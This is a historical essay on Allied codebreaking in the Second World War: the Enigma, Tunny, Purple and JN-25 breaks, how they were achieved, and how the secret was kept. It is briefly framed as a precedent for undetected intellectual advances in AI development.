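# Secret codebreaking as a precedent for hidden advances in AI

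## What did the codebreakers achieve, and from whom was it secret?

During the Second World War, Polish, British and American codebreakers read a large share of the secret radio messages of Germany, Italy and Japan. The Axis governments kept using most of the broken systems because they believed nobody else could read them. The American public heard about some of this work within months of the Japanese surrender, but the British government did not admit its part until 1974.

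People now also cite these cases in arguments about artificial intelligence, as a precedent for the claim that a purely intellectual advance can bring a large advantage and give a rival nothing to detect. An atomic bomb has to be tested and a new warship eventually has to sail, but breaking a cipher requires no test range or new weapon. The enemy sends the same messages as before, and the only change is who understands them. HistoryNet compares this to putting a mirror behind a card player's hand. Perhaps an AI developer could likewise find a much better method without giving its rivals any visible sign of it.

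### Ciphers, keys and decrypts

A cipher is a rule for making a message unreadable, usually letter by letter, in a way that the intended recipient can reverse. The key is the changeable setting of the rule, which sender and receiver share. For example, if the rule is to move each letter forward in the alphabet and the key is three, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn", and anyone who knows the key can turn it back. A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or digits from a codebook.

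Armed forces of the period relied on radio, which anyone with a receiver can pick up. They expected the enemy to hear their messages and trusted ciphers to keep them unreadable. An intercept is the message as a listening station records it. A decrypt is the readable text that a codebreaker recovers from an intercept. Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, is the work of recovering that text without the key.

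To read messages from a cipher machine, codebreakers must learn how the machine scrambles letters and find the current key. Their knowledge of the machine stays useful until the enemy alters it, but the key expires. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how the keys for the German Enigma machine changed every midnight, so the work began again each day. Hinsley had served at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Delay could make a solution worthless. *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* (Deutsch) mentions a message intercepted on 26 October 1939 whose setting the codebreakers did not find until 17 January 1940.

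### What the four main systems carried

Enigma was a machine that enciphered messages with rotating wired wheels. The German navy adopted it in 1926 and the army soon followed, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of the German and Allied intelligence services. By the start of the war, the police, the railways and the Nazi Party had their own versions. The armed forces used Enigma for everyday messages such as supply requests, status reports and orders to U-boats. Polish codebreakers read it in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France as war approached. Bletchley read the main air force key from early 1940 and the naval keys from mid-1941, and the Americans joined the work later. Coverage was never complete. In March 1944, Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages and solved the keys for just over half of them, including 62 per cent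 of the air force messages and 30 per cent of the army ones.

Tunny was the British name for the Lorenz cipher, which Germany used on teleprinter links between Berlin and its army groups and armies. These links carried the high command's intentions, assessments of the situation, and long arguments about what to do next. According to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), the British began regularly reading the first important link, between Berlin and Field Marshal Kesselring in Italy, at the end of May 1943. They broke the link to the German commander in France in March 1944, three months before the Normandy landings. There were eventually about 22 teleprinter links, and the British were generally reading four or five of them, some five to seven days late, though a week's delay did little harm for strategic discussion.

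Purple was the American name for the machine that encrypted Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. American codebreakers solved it in the summer of 1940, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, and then built their own machine to decipher the messages. ibiblio's *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* quotes a historian who says Washington also supplied decoding machines to the British and to General MacArthur. Some of the best material concerned Germany, because the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, Baron Oshima, reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo. Purple messages gave no warning of Pearl Harbor because the Japanese navy did not put its plans into diplomatic messages.

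The Japanese navy sent those plans in its main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25. American codebreakers had largely failed to break it before December 1941. After months of further work, Commander Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii could read enough of it to conclude that a major attack on Midway Island was coming, and in June 1942 American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers there. Safford's *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, written in 1944, also credits naval codebreaking with bringing about the Battle of the Coral Sea a month earlier.

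Ultra was the cover name for intelligence from high-grade German and other Axis ciphers, including Enigma and Tunny. Magic was the cover name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers, especially Purple.

### Secret from whom?

A break can be secret from the target, from other states or from the public, and one of them can learn of it while the others remain unaware. In 1943 the Soviet Union knew that Britain was reading Enigma, but Germany did not. The British sent Moscow summaries of what they learned, with a cover story that the information came from high-ranking German officers who leaked it through Switzerland. Meanwhile, at least around the time of the Battle of Kursk, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was passing actual decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London. According to Hinsley, the agent did not know about the official summaries and the British did not know about the agent.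 The British public did not learn of the break for another three decades.

| System | First break | When the target learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 1930s (Poland); early 1940 (Britain, air force key); mid-1941 (Britain, naval keys) | December 1945 in print, but a former head of German naval codebreaking still denied it in 1970 | Little-noticed books in 1967 and 1973; British admission in 1974 |
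| Tunny | Early successes by hand; regular reading of an important link from the end of May 1943 | After the war, with the rest of Ultra | 1970s at the earliest |
| Purple | Summer 1940 | Pearl Harbor hearings, 1945–46 | Pearl Harbor hearings, 1945–46 |
| JN-25 | First half of 1942 | December 1945 | December 1945, in a letter that mentions Midway but does not name the code |

The table's date for naval Enigma depends on what counts as a break. Hinsley dates the reading of naval Enigma to the beginning of June 1941, and Ratcliff dates it to August. Deutsch's account probably explains the difference. In May the British captured lists of settings from German vessels, which let them read the traffic for two months, and in August the lists ran out.

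Magic became public because Congress wanted to know who was to blame for Pearl Harbor. The wartime inquiries had kept it secret, but a joint committee of Congress opened its hearings on 15 November 1945, and the Truman administration released the relevant classified documents, including Magic translations. *Doing It Until We Got It Right* (2023), a short history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, records that the findings filled 40 volumes in 1946.

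The most damaging exhibit was a letter of 27 September 1944, which the NSA has since declassified. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote it to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, to persuade him not to raise the subject in his campaign. To do so, Marshall had to describe the machine that deciphered Japanese diplomatic messages. He said that without deciphered messages the American fleet would almost certainly have been 3,000 miles out of place at Midway. He also said that the Americans had German codes, and warned that the least suspicion could wipe out the whole source "almost in an instant".

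Marshall asked the committee to cut the references to German codes. It refused, and TIME reported in December 1945 that publication had given the Germans "their first knowledge" of the break. By 10 December a New Zealand newspaper was quoting the letter in *Pearl Harbour Muddle*, now in the Papers Past archive. A second article, TIME's *Pearl Harbor*, said the most potent secret weapon of the war had perhaps been a "harmless little machine" and not the atomic bomb. It credited that machine with Coral Sea and Midway, confusing Purple with the naval code, so even people who now knew the secret were unclear about what the codebreakers had broken.

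William Friedman, the Army Security Agency's director of communications research, was alarmed by the congressional hearings on Pearl Harbor. In a draft for the agency, *Minimizing Adverse Effects of the Joint Congressional Pearl Harbor Investigation* (Friedman, 1945), he held that the hearings had already disclosed enough to put every government in the world on guard. He expected other states to improve their ciphers, and feared that American codebreaking success would be "a glory of the past" within a few years unless Congress paid for more research. His forecast should be discounted a little because he was also arguing for money.

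"Hidden for decades" is therefore false of Purple, since the break became public about five years later, and of JN-25, where the interval was even shorter. It is largely true of Ultra, although a close reader of the newspapers in December 1945 could have learned that the Allies had read German codes. That report had no lasting effect. A Polish book of 1967 claimed that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, but former German officers dismissed this as wishful thinking. Captain Heinz Bonatz, who had once run the German navy's codebreaking service, maintained in 1970 that the Allies could not have read the ciphers regularly, partly because they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. Gustave Bertrand told much of the story in a French book of 1973, but Deutsch recalls that it attracted little notice in Britain or America. The Allied success became common knowledge only in 1974, with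 F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* and the British admission.

Ultra and Magic each gave roughly five years of advantage over their targets. The decades of secrecy after 1945 count for less in judging that advantage, because Germany had surrendered and its armed forces no longer had messages to protect. Secrecy in those decades kept the codebreaking hidden from the public and other governments.

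### What the advantage was worth

In his 1993 talk, Hinsley concluded that Ultra had shortened the war in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean and Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He left out the Far East because historians had not yet done the research.

Hinsley thought that without Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted messages, the invasion of France would have had to wait until 1946. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of Allied shipping a month. Bletchley then broke the naval Enigma, the British steered convoys around the waiting submarines, and the monthly average for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons. By one calculation that Hinsley cites, this saved about 350 ships. In North Africa, decrypts guided attacks on the supply ships of Rommel, the German commander. The British general who faced him in 1942 believed that Rommel would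 have reached Cairo without Ultra. Losing Egypt would have delayed the reopening of the Mediterranean by at least a year. The Normandy landings also relied on Ultra. Before the fleet sailed, the Allies had correctly identified and located the 58 German divisions in the west, apart from two errors of operational importance.

The tonnages and the dates of the decrypts come from the records, but the year 1946 comes from Hinsley's counterfactual account of the war. He called counterfactual history "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", but defended it as the only way to grasp what Ultra had contributed. When a listener asked whether the atomic bomb would have ended the war sooner anyway, he replied that strict counterfactual history could not take the bomb into account, though he thought its use on Germany quite likely in the war he had sketched. If the bomb was going to be ready in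 1945 whatever happened in France, the upper end of his range, four extra years of fighting, is hard to believe. Hinsley also gave a lower figure on other occasions. The British Academy memoir *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports him saying that the war might have lasted as much as two years longer, and certainly one.

Other historians put the effect lower. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, called intelligence a "secondary factor" in a 1976 address that Deutsch quotes. He thought the Allies would have won through manpower, industry and better leadership even if they had had the worst intelligence in the world and their enemies the best. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the BBC in 2020 that Bletchley was "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is" (*Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*).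 He accepts that it hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed.

Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Kahn was talking about who would win, and Hinsley agreed with him, dismissing in both of his lectures the idea that Ultra won the war. The BBC article attributes to the official history the view that the outcome would have been uncertain without Bletchley, but this does not match what Hinsley, its principal author, said in either lecture. Ferris and Hinsley do disagree about how Ultra affected the length of the war. No record can settle that question, because it depends on how long the war would have lasted without Ultra.

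Historians also disagree about individual battles. Ratcliff writes that the codebreakers read the main air force key in time to help Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, but Hinsley found "no substance" in claims that Ultra was of value there. Hinsley's verdict deserves more weight because he had compared the decrypts with what commanders knew and did at the time.

Kahn also pointed out that "Ultra itself became useful when we had the power to exploit it." At Alamein in October 1942, the British had a continuous stream of decrypts, but they also had about five times the enemy's strength in tanks and aircraft, and Hinsley attributed the victory more to that advantage than to the decrypts. In May 1941, they had full details of the German plan to seize Crete early enough to prepare, and they made the attack very costly for the Germans but still lost the island.

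## How much of each break was an idea, and how much was machinery or stolen material?

Breaking Enigma took new mathematics. It also took documents that a German official sold to France, codebooks that British sailors seized from enemy ships, and more than 200 specially built machines. The Americans solved Purple and the British solved Tunny without seeing either machine, but they still needed help from their own government's files or from careless operators. "Purely intellectual advance" is therefore too simple a description, although it fits Purple much better than naval Enigma.

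### How Enigma scrambled a letter

When an Enigma operator typed a letter, a bulb lit up under a different letter. Marian Rejewski, the Polish mathematician who first solved the German military machine, describes the current's path from key to bulb in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980). The current first passed through a plugboard, where cables swapped some letters in pairs. It then crossed three rotors, wheels with 26 electrical contacts on each side and irregular wiring in between, so a current that entered at one letter left at another. A fixed wheel called the reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard again to the bulb. The right-hand rotor turned one place with every letter typed, which changed the whole substitution. The other two turned much less often.

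The reflector made the machine convenient, because the same setting could both encipher and decipher. If E came out as A, then A came out as E. But the reflector also prevented any letter from coming out as itself, which later helped the British.

From December 1938, operators chose three of five rotors and put them in the machine in a chosen order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders. Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, which gives 26³ = 17,576 combinations. Ten plugboard cables can pair up 20 of the 26 letters in about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ ways. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A machine that tried ten settings a second would need around 500 billion years to try them all.

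Nearly all of that number comes from the plugboard. Without it there are only 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, and the same machine would try them all in 29 hours. Polish and British codebreakers both found patterns in the messages that the plugboard could not change, so they could search for the rotor setting first and work out the plugboard afterwards.

### Rejewski's attack of 1932

In 1932 the machine had only three rotors and six cables, but Rejewski did not know the wiring inside the rotors. He started from the way German operators began their messages. Each day they all set their machines to the same basic position. For each message, the operator then chose a three-letter key, typed it twice, and put the six resulting cipher letters at the front of the message. The first and fourth cipher letters therefore stood for the same plain letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third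 and sixth.

Rejewski gives three openings as an example: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Going from the first letter to the fourth in each, d leads to v, v leads to p, and p leads to f, which makes the chain d-v-p-f. About 80 messages from one day were usually enough to complete the chains for the whole alphabet. On one day the result was:

(dvpfkxgzyo) (eijmunqlht) (bc) (rw) (a) (s)

Each bracket is a cycle, in which the last letter leads back to the first. The cycles come in pairs of equal length, here 10 and 10, 2 and 2, 1 and 1. Rejewski proved that this must happen because Enigma swaps letters in pairs at every position. He could also use the theorem in reverse, since two letters that the machine swaps at the first position must lie in different cycles of the same length. In this example, a and s each stand alone, so the machine must swap them. The two cycles of ten letters can be matched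 in 10 ways and the two cycles of two letters in 2, which leaves 20 possibilities for the first position. The same count for the other two pairs of positions gives 27 and 13, so 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 possibilities remained for that day.

To choose among them, Rejewski relied on the operators' bad habits. If many operators liked keys such as jjj, he could guess that a certain opening stood for jjj and check whether other openings then became ppp or zzz. He admitted that finding such habits took long tests, imagination and "an ounce of luck".

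He now knew exactly how the machine scrambled the alphabet at each of the first six positions. For the first position he could write:

A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

Here A is the known scrambling, S is the plugboard, N is the right-hand rotor, and Q is everything to the left of that rotor. P is a turn of one place, and ⁻¹ means the step in reverse. The other five equations differ only in how far the rotor has turned. Rejewski therefore had six equations with three unknowns, S, N and Q, and he never found out whether anyone could solve them without more information.

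In December 1932 the French gave the Poles tables of German keys that included the plugboard connections. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, had sold such documents to French intelligence. The plugboard connections gave Rejewski S, so he could combine the equations to eliminate Q and solve for N, the wiring of the right-hand rotor. The Germans changed the order of the rotors from time to time, so each rotor was eventually on the right, and the same method gave him the wiring of all three.

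Rejewski thought he could, at least in theory, have managed without Schmidt's tables. He would have needed two days with the same rotor setting but different plugboard settings. There were 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 rotor settings at the time, so the chance of such a pair reaches one half after about 380 days. He would then have faced a long calculation with many cases to check. On this estimate, the stolen tables saved the Poles a year or more, but would have been of little use without Rejewski's equations.

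Once the Poles knew the wiring, they still had to find a new key every day. The plugboard changes which letters appear in the cycles but not how long the cycles are, so a pattern such as 10, 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 depends only on the rotors. The Poles built a device, the cyclometer, that showed the cycle lengths for any rotor setting by lighting bulbs, and used it to catalogue all 105,456 settings. They could then find the day's rotor setting by looking up its pattern, until a change in German procedure in September 1938 made the catalogue useless. Henryk Zygalski then devised a method that used perforated sheets.

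The British were far behind the Poles. According to the website *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, in early 1938 the codebreaker Dilly Knox did not know the order in which the wires entered the rotors, and had apparently not learned that operators enciphered the message key twice. The British received the Polish methods and copies of the machine after a meeting in Warsaw on 25 July 1939. Klima and Sigmon (2022), in *The Polish Cryptanalysis of Enigma*, argue that the British and American work might otherwise have taken much longer.

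### Turing's crib and the bombe

The Polish methods worked only while the Germans enciphered the message key twice. Alan Turing, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, based his method on a crib, which is plain text that the codebreaker guesses a message contains. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), a wartime manual published decades later, works through the crib KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT, which means "no additions to the preliminary report" (Q stands for CH).

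The codebreaker first had to find where in the message the guessed phrase, or crib, began. No letter could encipher to itself, so any placement that lined up a crib letter with the same cipher letter was wrong. A random cipher letter differs from a given crib letter with probability 25/26, so a wrong placement of a 20-letter crib survives with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46 per cent. The rule removed just over half of the wrong placements before anyone tested any rotor settings.

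The next step was to look for loops. In Turing's example, E became A at both position 2 and position 5 of the crib. If the plugboard swaps E with L, then with the correct rotor setting the rotors turn L into H at position 2, so H must be A's partner on the plugboard. At position 5 the rotors turn H back into L, which agrees with the starting assumption. If the plugboard instead swaps E with X, the rotors turn X into N at position 2 and N into W at position 5. E can't have both X and W as partners, so X is wrong.

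If every possible partner for E leads to a contradiction, the rotor setting must be wrong, and the codebreaker can discard it without knowing anything about the plugboard.

The bombe did this reasoning with electric current. It contained many sets of Enigma rotors, which its operators connected in the pattern of the loops. Each of 26 wires stood for one possible partner of E, and a connection between two wires meant that one assumption implied the other. At a wrong rotor setting, current put into one wire usually spread to all 26, and the bombe moved to the next setting after a tenth of a second. At the right setting, the wire for the true partner had no connection to the others. Current that started in a wrong wire could then reach up to 25 wires but not the true one, as happened with L in Turing's example. The machine then stopped, and the staff checked the setting by hand.

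Gordon Welchman, another Bletchley mathematician, improved the bombe with the diagonal board. If the plugboard joins A to H, it also joins H to A, so Welchman connected the terminal for "A's partner is H" to the terminal for "H's partner is A". A deduction about A then also gave one about H, which could lead to others elsewhere in the crib. This exposed more contradictions, so Bletchley could use shorter cribs with fewer loops.

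Turing gives the expected number of stops for each rotor order as 26⁴⁻ᶜ × f, where c is the number of independent loops and f is the share of stops that survive the diagonal board's extra checks. If the loops and their branches link ten letters, f is 0.016. With three loops, the bombe would then stop about 0.4 times for each rotor order, compared with about 26 times without the board. Turing considered more than five stops hardly practical, so a crib like this was usable only with the board.

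Welchman's board also used ordinary wiring to do the job of an electronic device that the codebreakers had requested from engineers. The device was meant to test all 26 partners of a letter at once, and Turing thought the engineers would probably have produced one after a few more months of experiments.

But the method was of little use without a machine. If a clerk took one minute to test each rotor setting (an invented figure), testing all 1,054,560 would take two years, and the key changed every midnight. By Turing's figures, a bombe took about 25 minutes for one rotor order, or 25 hours for all 60, so several bombes working together could finish in time to be useful. A wartime assessment that Sale quotes in *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* divides the chief credit for inventing the bombe between Turing, Welchman and Keen, the engineer who developed it. Carter, in *The Turing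 Bombe*, compares the result to an industrial production line.

### What sailors took from German ships

The German navy used Enigma more carefully. Its operators chose from eight rotors, which gives 336 possible orders, and disguised their message keys with secret tables. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) explains that the codebreakers also knew too little about what naval messages said to guess good cribs. Some of the cribs that the naval section supplied in 1940 had 100,000 possible versions, and testing them would have taken at least eight months even with enough bombes. Frank Birch, the head of the section, believed at the time that his staff were supplying cribs of "90% certainty" and that Turing was wasting them.

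Turing's partial answer was Banburismus, a statistical method that compared pairs of messages to identify some of the rotors. It could reduce the 336 rotor orders to between 3 and 60. But it needed the secret tables, which Bletchley could reconstruct only after reading enough messages.

Captured documents broke this circle. In March 1941 the British took the February keys from the trawler *Krebs* and used them to reconstruct the tables. In May they captured the June keys from the weather ship *München* and boarded the submarine U-110, where they found an indicator book, a copy of the tables, another set of June keys and the short signal book that U-boats used. Bletchley could then read June's messages as they arrived. The British took the July keys from another weather ship, *Lauenburg*.

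The weather codebook captured from the submarine U-559 shows most clearly what a capture could add. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley lost access to their messages for more than ten months. It had already worked out the new rotor's wiring by analysis, but it lacked cribs. U-boats shortened their weather reports with the codebook before enciphering them, and German shore stations rebroadcast the same data in a weaker cipher that Bletchley could read. Anyone with the codebook could turn the broadcast back into the exact text the U-boat had enciphered, which gave a reliable crib. The Germans had introduced a new edition of the codebook in January 1942, so earlier copies no longer worked.

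On 30 October 1942 Anthony Fasson, Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown recovered the new edition from U-559 before it sank. Fasson and Grazier drowned while trying to bring out more equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma, which Bletchley did not need. Bletchley broke back into the U-boat messages on 13 December.

Erskine concludes that without the captured documents the naval breaks would have come considerably later. How much later is hard to say, because machine time could partly replace the documents. In June 1941 Bletchley had only one bombe generally available for naval work, and it would have needed almost seven days to try all 336 wheel orders on a single crib. Two years later there were enough bombes to do this routinely, and Bletchley gave up Banburismus.

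Captures, unlike mathematical work, also risked alerting the enemy. When the Royal Navy seized the patrol boat *Schiff 26* in April 1940, most of the sailors at the navy's base in Scapa Flow heard about it. In 1942 the British apparently decided against a special raid for U-boat documents because it might have alarmed the Germans, and the British could have lost access to the naval messages they were still reading.

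### Purple without a captured machine

Japan introduced Purple on 20 February 1939. The Americans had already solved its predecessor, which they called the A machine, but they had no Purple machine and no drawings of one. The NSA's *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine*, which William Friedman wrote in October 1940, describes how his team worked out the design from intercepted messages.

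Purple's designers had kept a weakness of the A machine. Both machines divided the alphabet into a group of 6 letters and a group of 20, and replaced each letter with one from the same group. When the six included common letters such as E and A, all six appeared unusually often in the cipher text, which helped the Americans recognise the division in the first messages they received. They found that the machine scrambled the six letters in 25 different ways, always in the same sequence. By 10 April 1939 they could decipher these letters in almost any long message.

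That gave them a skeleton of the text. On a day when the six letters were E, Q, A, D, R and H, one message began:

.HE.A.A.E.E...ER..E..REQ.E....HA.

The missing letters make "The Japanese Government requests that". Japanese text was much harder, partly because the Foreign Ministry used a long list of arbitrary abbreviations. But some messages quoted English documents, and Army intelligence helped find the originals in American government files. The team used these to reconstruct 90 or 95 per cent of some messages. A paraphrase of one message in an older Japanese code also helped.

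The 20 remaining letters still showed no pattern. The team needed at least 20 messages from the same day with the same starting setting, but the machine had 120 such settings and the Americans had rarely found even two messages that matched. So the team found a way to convert messages from different days to a common basis, and eventually had six they could compare. On 20 September 1940, they found repeated sequences in tables of these six messages. A week later they delivered their first two translations.

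The American codebreakers deduced from these patterns that the machine used rotary switches of the type used in automatic telephone exchanges. The work took 18 months, according to the NSA report, which does not give any one person most of the credit. Punch-card machines did much of the counting, but the Americans stole nothing from Japan.

### Tunny and the two long messages

Tunny enciphered teleprinter text, in which each character consists of five on-or-off signals. The machine used its setting to generate a long stream of characters, called the key stream, and added it to the message signal by signal. Adding two equal signals gave "off" and adding two different signals gave "on", so adding the same key stream again restored the message.

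This kind of cipher fails if an operator uses a setting twice. If C₁ and C₂ are two plain messages, Z₁ and Z₂ are their cipher texts, and K is the key stream, then Z₁ = C₁ + K and Z₂ = C₂ + K. Adding the two cipher texts cancels K and leaves C₁ + C₂. The codebreaker tries a likely word at each place in one message and checks whether readable German appears in the other.

On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent two long messages from Vienna to Athens with the same setting. In *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman recounts how he separated them in about ten days. They were two versions of the same report, with different spacing and punctuation, so each helped him guess the other. Subtracting the plain text from the cipher text gave him 3,976 characters of key stream.

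For three or four months nobody could explain how a machine had produced the key. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, then tried writing one of its five signals in rows of 575, a length he chose from patterns in the message settings. In his 1998 lecture *FISH and I*, Tutte admits that he had little faith in this and "thought it best to seem busy". He noticed repeated patterns running diagonally down the page, which meant that his rows were one place too long. Rows of 574 worked better, and rows of 41, a factor of 574, worked better still. This revealed a wheel with 41 positions. Other members of the section joined in, and together they worked out all twelve wheels. They first saw a machine after Germany surrendered.

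Tutte thought the German cipher would have stayed unbroken if the Germans had made only one mistake. Repeating the setting gave away the key stream, but the codebreakers could analyze it only because the Germans had also chosen poor patterns for some of the wheels. When the British recovered another 1,000 characters of key stream in 1942, the old method failed because the Germans had improved the patterns.

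The British at first read Tunny by hand, mostly with the help of similar mistakes. Once the Germans stopped revealing their wheel settings at the start of messages, Tutte proposed a statistical test. Two of the wheels had 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible combinations of starting positions. The combined wheel pattern would agree with a corresponding pattern in the cipher text about 50 per cent of the time at a wrong position, but up to 55 per cent at the right one. For a message of 4,000 characters, the test required about five million comparisons to find the positions of just two of the twelve wheels. According to MacTutor's biography *Bill Tutte*, Post Office engineers under Tommy Flowers therefore built Colossus, arguably the world's first electronic computer, in 1943.

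### The cases compared

| Break | Main idea | Operator error or habit | Stolen, captured or shared material | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma wiring, 1932 | Cycles in the doubled message key | Predictable keys such as jjj | Schmidt's key tables | None |
| Enigma, wartime cribs | Loops that test the rotors without the plugboard | Predictable wording | Polish methods and replica machines | Heavy, for each new key |
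| Naval Enigma | Banburismus; cribs from weather reports | Same weather data sent in a weaker cipher | Keys, tables, codebooks and three rotors | Heavy, especially without captured tables |
| Purple, 1939–40 | The 6 and 20 split; comparing messages from different days | A message repeated in an older code | None from Japan; English originals from American files | Punch-card counting |
| Tunny design, 1941–42 | Finding the length of a wheel from repeats | One setting used for two long messages | None | None |
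| Tunny, later reading | Statistical test of wheel positions | Less important than before | None | Heavy, with Colossus |

Purple comes closest to a "purely intellectual" break, whether that means taking nothing from the enemy except radio messages or needing only thought to keep reading them. Within a month of the break, the Americans were deciphering messages on a hand-operated machine they had built themselves. Tunny meets the first definition and Enigma does not, though Tunny's design might have stayed unknown if one operator in Vienna had changed his setting before resending a report. Neither wartime Enigma nor the later Tunny meets the second, because each new key required a search too large to do by hand.

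## How did an industry of thousands of people stay unnoticed?

Britain and the United States needed factories, listening stations, offices and probably more than 20,000 people to search for new keys every day. An outsider could have seen most of the buildings and watched the staff come and go, but the buildings looked much like other wartime offices and factories, and the methods and decrypts stayed hidden. At least two reports of Allied codebreakers with large punch-card installations reached Germany, but neither led to a serious inquiry.

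### How large the effort was

The British codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, had a staff of 130 in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park* puts the staff at nearly 10,000 in 1945. Three-quarters of them were women, and few were older than 24. In Newnham College's *Research uncovers secrets of Newnham women sent to codebreak at Bletchley Park*, the Bletchley Park Trust's head of content puts the total at nearly 9,000, including the outstations, smaller sites that worked for Bletchley. The two counts may refer to different months or include different groups. Even by the lower count, the staff grew almost seventyfold in six years.

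Few of these people broke ciphers as Turing or Knox did. Most took down radio messages, carried papers, kept indexes or ran machines. The work also extended well beyond Bletchley. According to Wigston Historical Society's *Roll of Honour*, the official list of veterans includes staff of the armed forces' listening stations and the Post Office engineers who worked on Colossus at Dollis Hill in London.

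The British Tabulating Machine Company, which made punch-card equipment, built the British bombes at Letchworth, a town north of London. In Dayton, Ohio, the National Cash Register Company built bombes for the US Navy. Together the two factories produced more than 200. Dayton Codebreakers' *Personnel numbers* (1945) reproduces a memo of June 1945 showing that the Navy's laboratory at Dayton was largest in the summer and autumn of 1943, with up to 425 naval personnel and 782 civilians. By August 1944 only 400 civilians remained, so outsiders had about a year to notice the factory at its busiest.

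The US Army's codebreakers worked at Arlington Hall in Virginia and the Navy's in Washington, both on the grounds of former girls' schools. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a top-secret article that the NSA released in 2007, Meyer mentions 13,000 workers in "the two cryptanalytic centers". He probably means these two, because the same sentence refers to Washington cab drivers. If so, the British and American centres together employed about 22,000 people, many of whom worked on Japanese ciphers. Meyer gives the 13,000 figure in an aside, so it is only a rough guide.

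### What an observer could have seen

Bletchley Park was a country house beside a railway town. Google Arts & Culture recounts that in August 1938, a party from the codebreaking agency and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, spent about a month there posing as "Captain Ridley's Shooting Party". That story could explain a few strangers, but not the thousands of young women who later arrived in shifts.

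By then the war was a better explanation, because the government had taken over country houses all over Britain and large numbers of women were doing clerical work for the armed forces. It also helped that the navy posted its women at Bletchley to "HMS Pembroke V", which sounds like a ship. Some of them had joined up to see the world but were sent to inland Buckinghamshire, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Women Were Key to WWII Code-Breaking at Bletchley Park*.

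| Part of the effort | What an outsider could see | The ordinary explanation | What stayed out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Huts, office blocks and a large young staff working shifts | A records office or a military headquarters | The decrypts and the people who received them |
| Letchworth and Dayton | Factories making electrical machinery | Office machines or general war work | What the machines were for |
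| Listening stations | Aerials and radio operators | Military radio | Whether anyone could read the messages |
| Arlington Hall and the Navy's centre in Washington | Guarded former schools full of clerks | The growth of wartime government | Which ciphers the staff had broken |
| The mathematical methods | Nothing | None needed | Everything |

The aerials were the strongest clue because they showed that somebody was listening. But the Germans already assumed that, and a photograph from the air could not show whether anyone deciphered the messages the operators wrote down.

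The bombes were a distinctive sign of the codebreaking effort, but only people inside guarded rooms could see them. Each one carried rows of lettered drums that reproduced the action of Enigma's rotors, and a visitor who knew the Enigma machine might have recognised the resemblance from a few feet away.

### What insiders could give away

Thousands of people entered those rooms every day. Bletchley limited what they could reveal by telling each person only what their work required, a practice called compartmentation. A woman who operated a bombe could work a whole shift without reading a German message. Oliver Lawn, a veteran quoted by BCS, the British computing society, recalled that the workers "knew nothing about what anyone else did". Even the place names revealed little, because "Hut 6" meant a section of the organisation and not a particular building.

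The law discouraged people from talking about the little they knew. New recruits had to sign the Official Secrets Act, often before anyone told them what the job was, according to War History Online's *The Women Who Decoded German Enigma At Bletchley Park*. The Act applied to everyone in Britain whether they signed it or not, so signing served mainly as a warning. Censors also checked letters going abroad and kept military secrets out of the newspapers. More leaked through the American press. Meyer reports that German cryptanalysts drew some conclusions from wartime American newspaper articles, and from a book by Herbert Yardley, who had run an American codebreaking office in the 1920s.

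Compartmentation protected the details of the codebreaking better than its existence. Meyer points out that thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theatres knew that signals intelligence was a big effort and that the Allies were reading high-level German messages. Very few knew which radio links and keys the codebreakers had solved, how they had done it, or how quickly they produced decrypts. He suspects that some airmen who were shot down over Europe knew more than they should have. He also repeats stories, which he calls apocryphal, that Washington cab drivers could point out the codebreaking centres.

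Germany had no reliable spy in Britain to pass on pub gossip from Bletchley that might have been dangerous in peacetime. MI5, the British security service, had caught the German agents in Britain or turned them into double agents, and it controlled what they reported.

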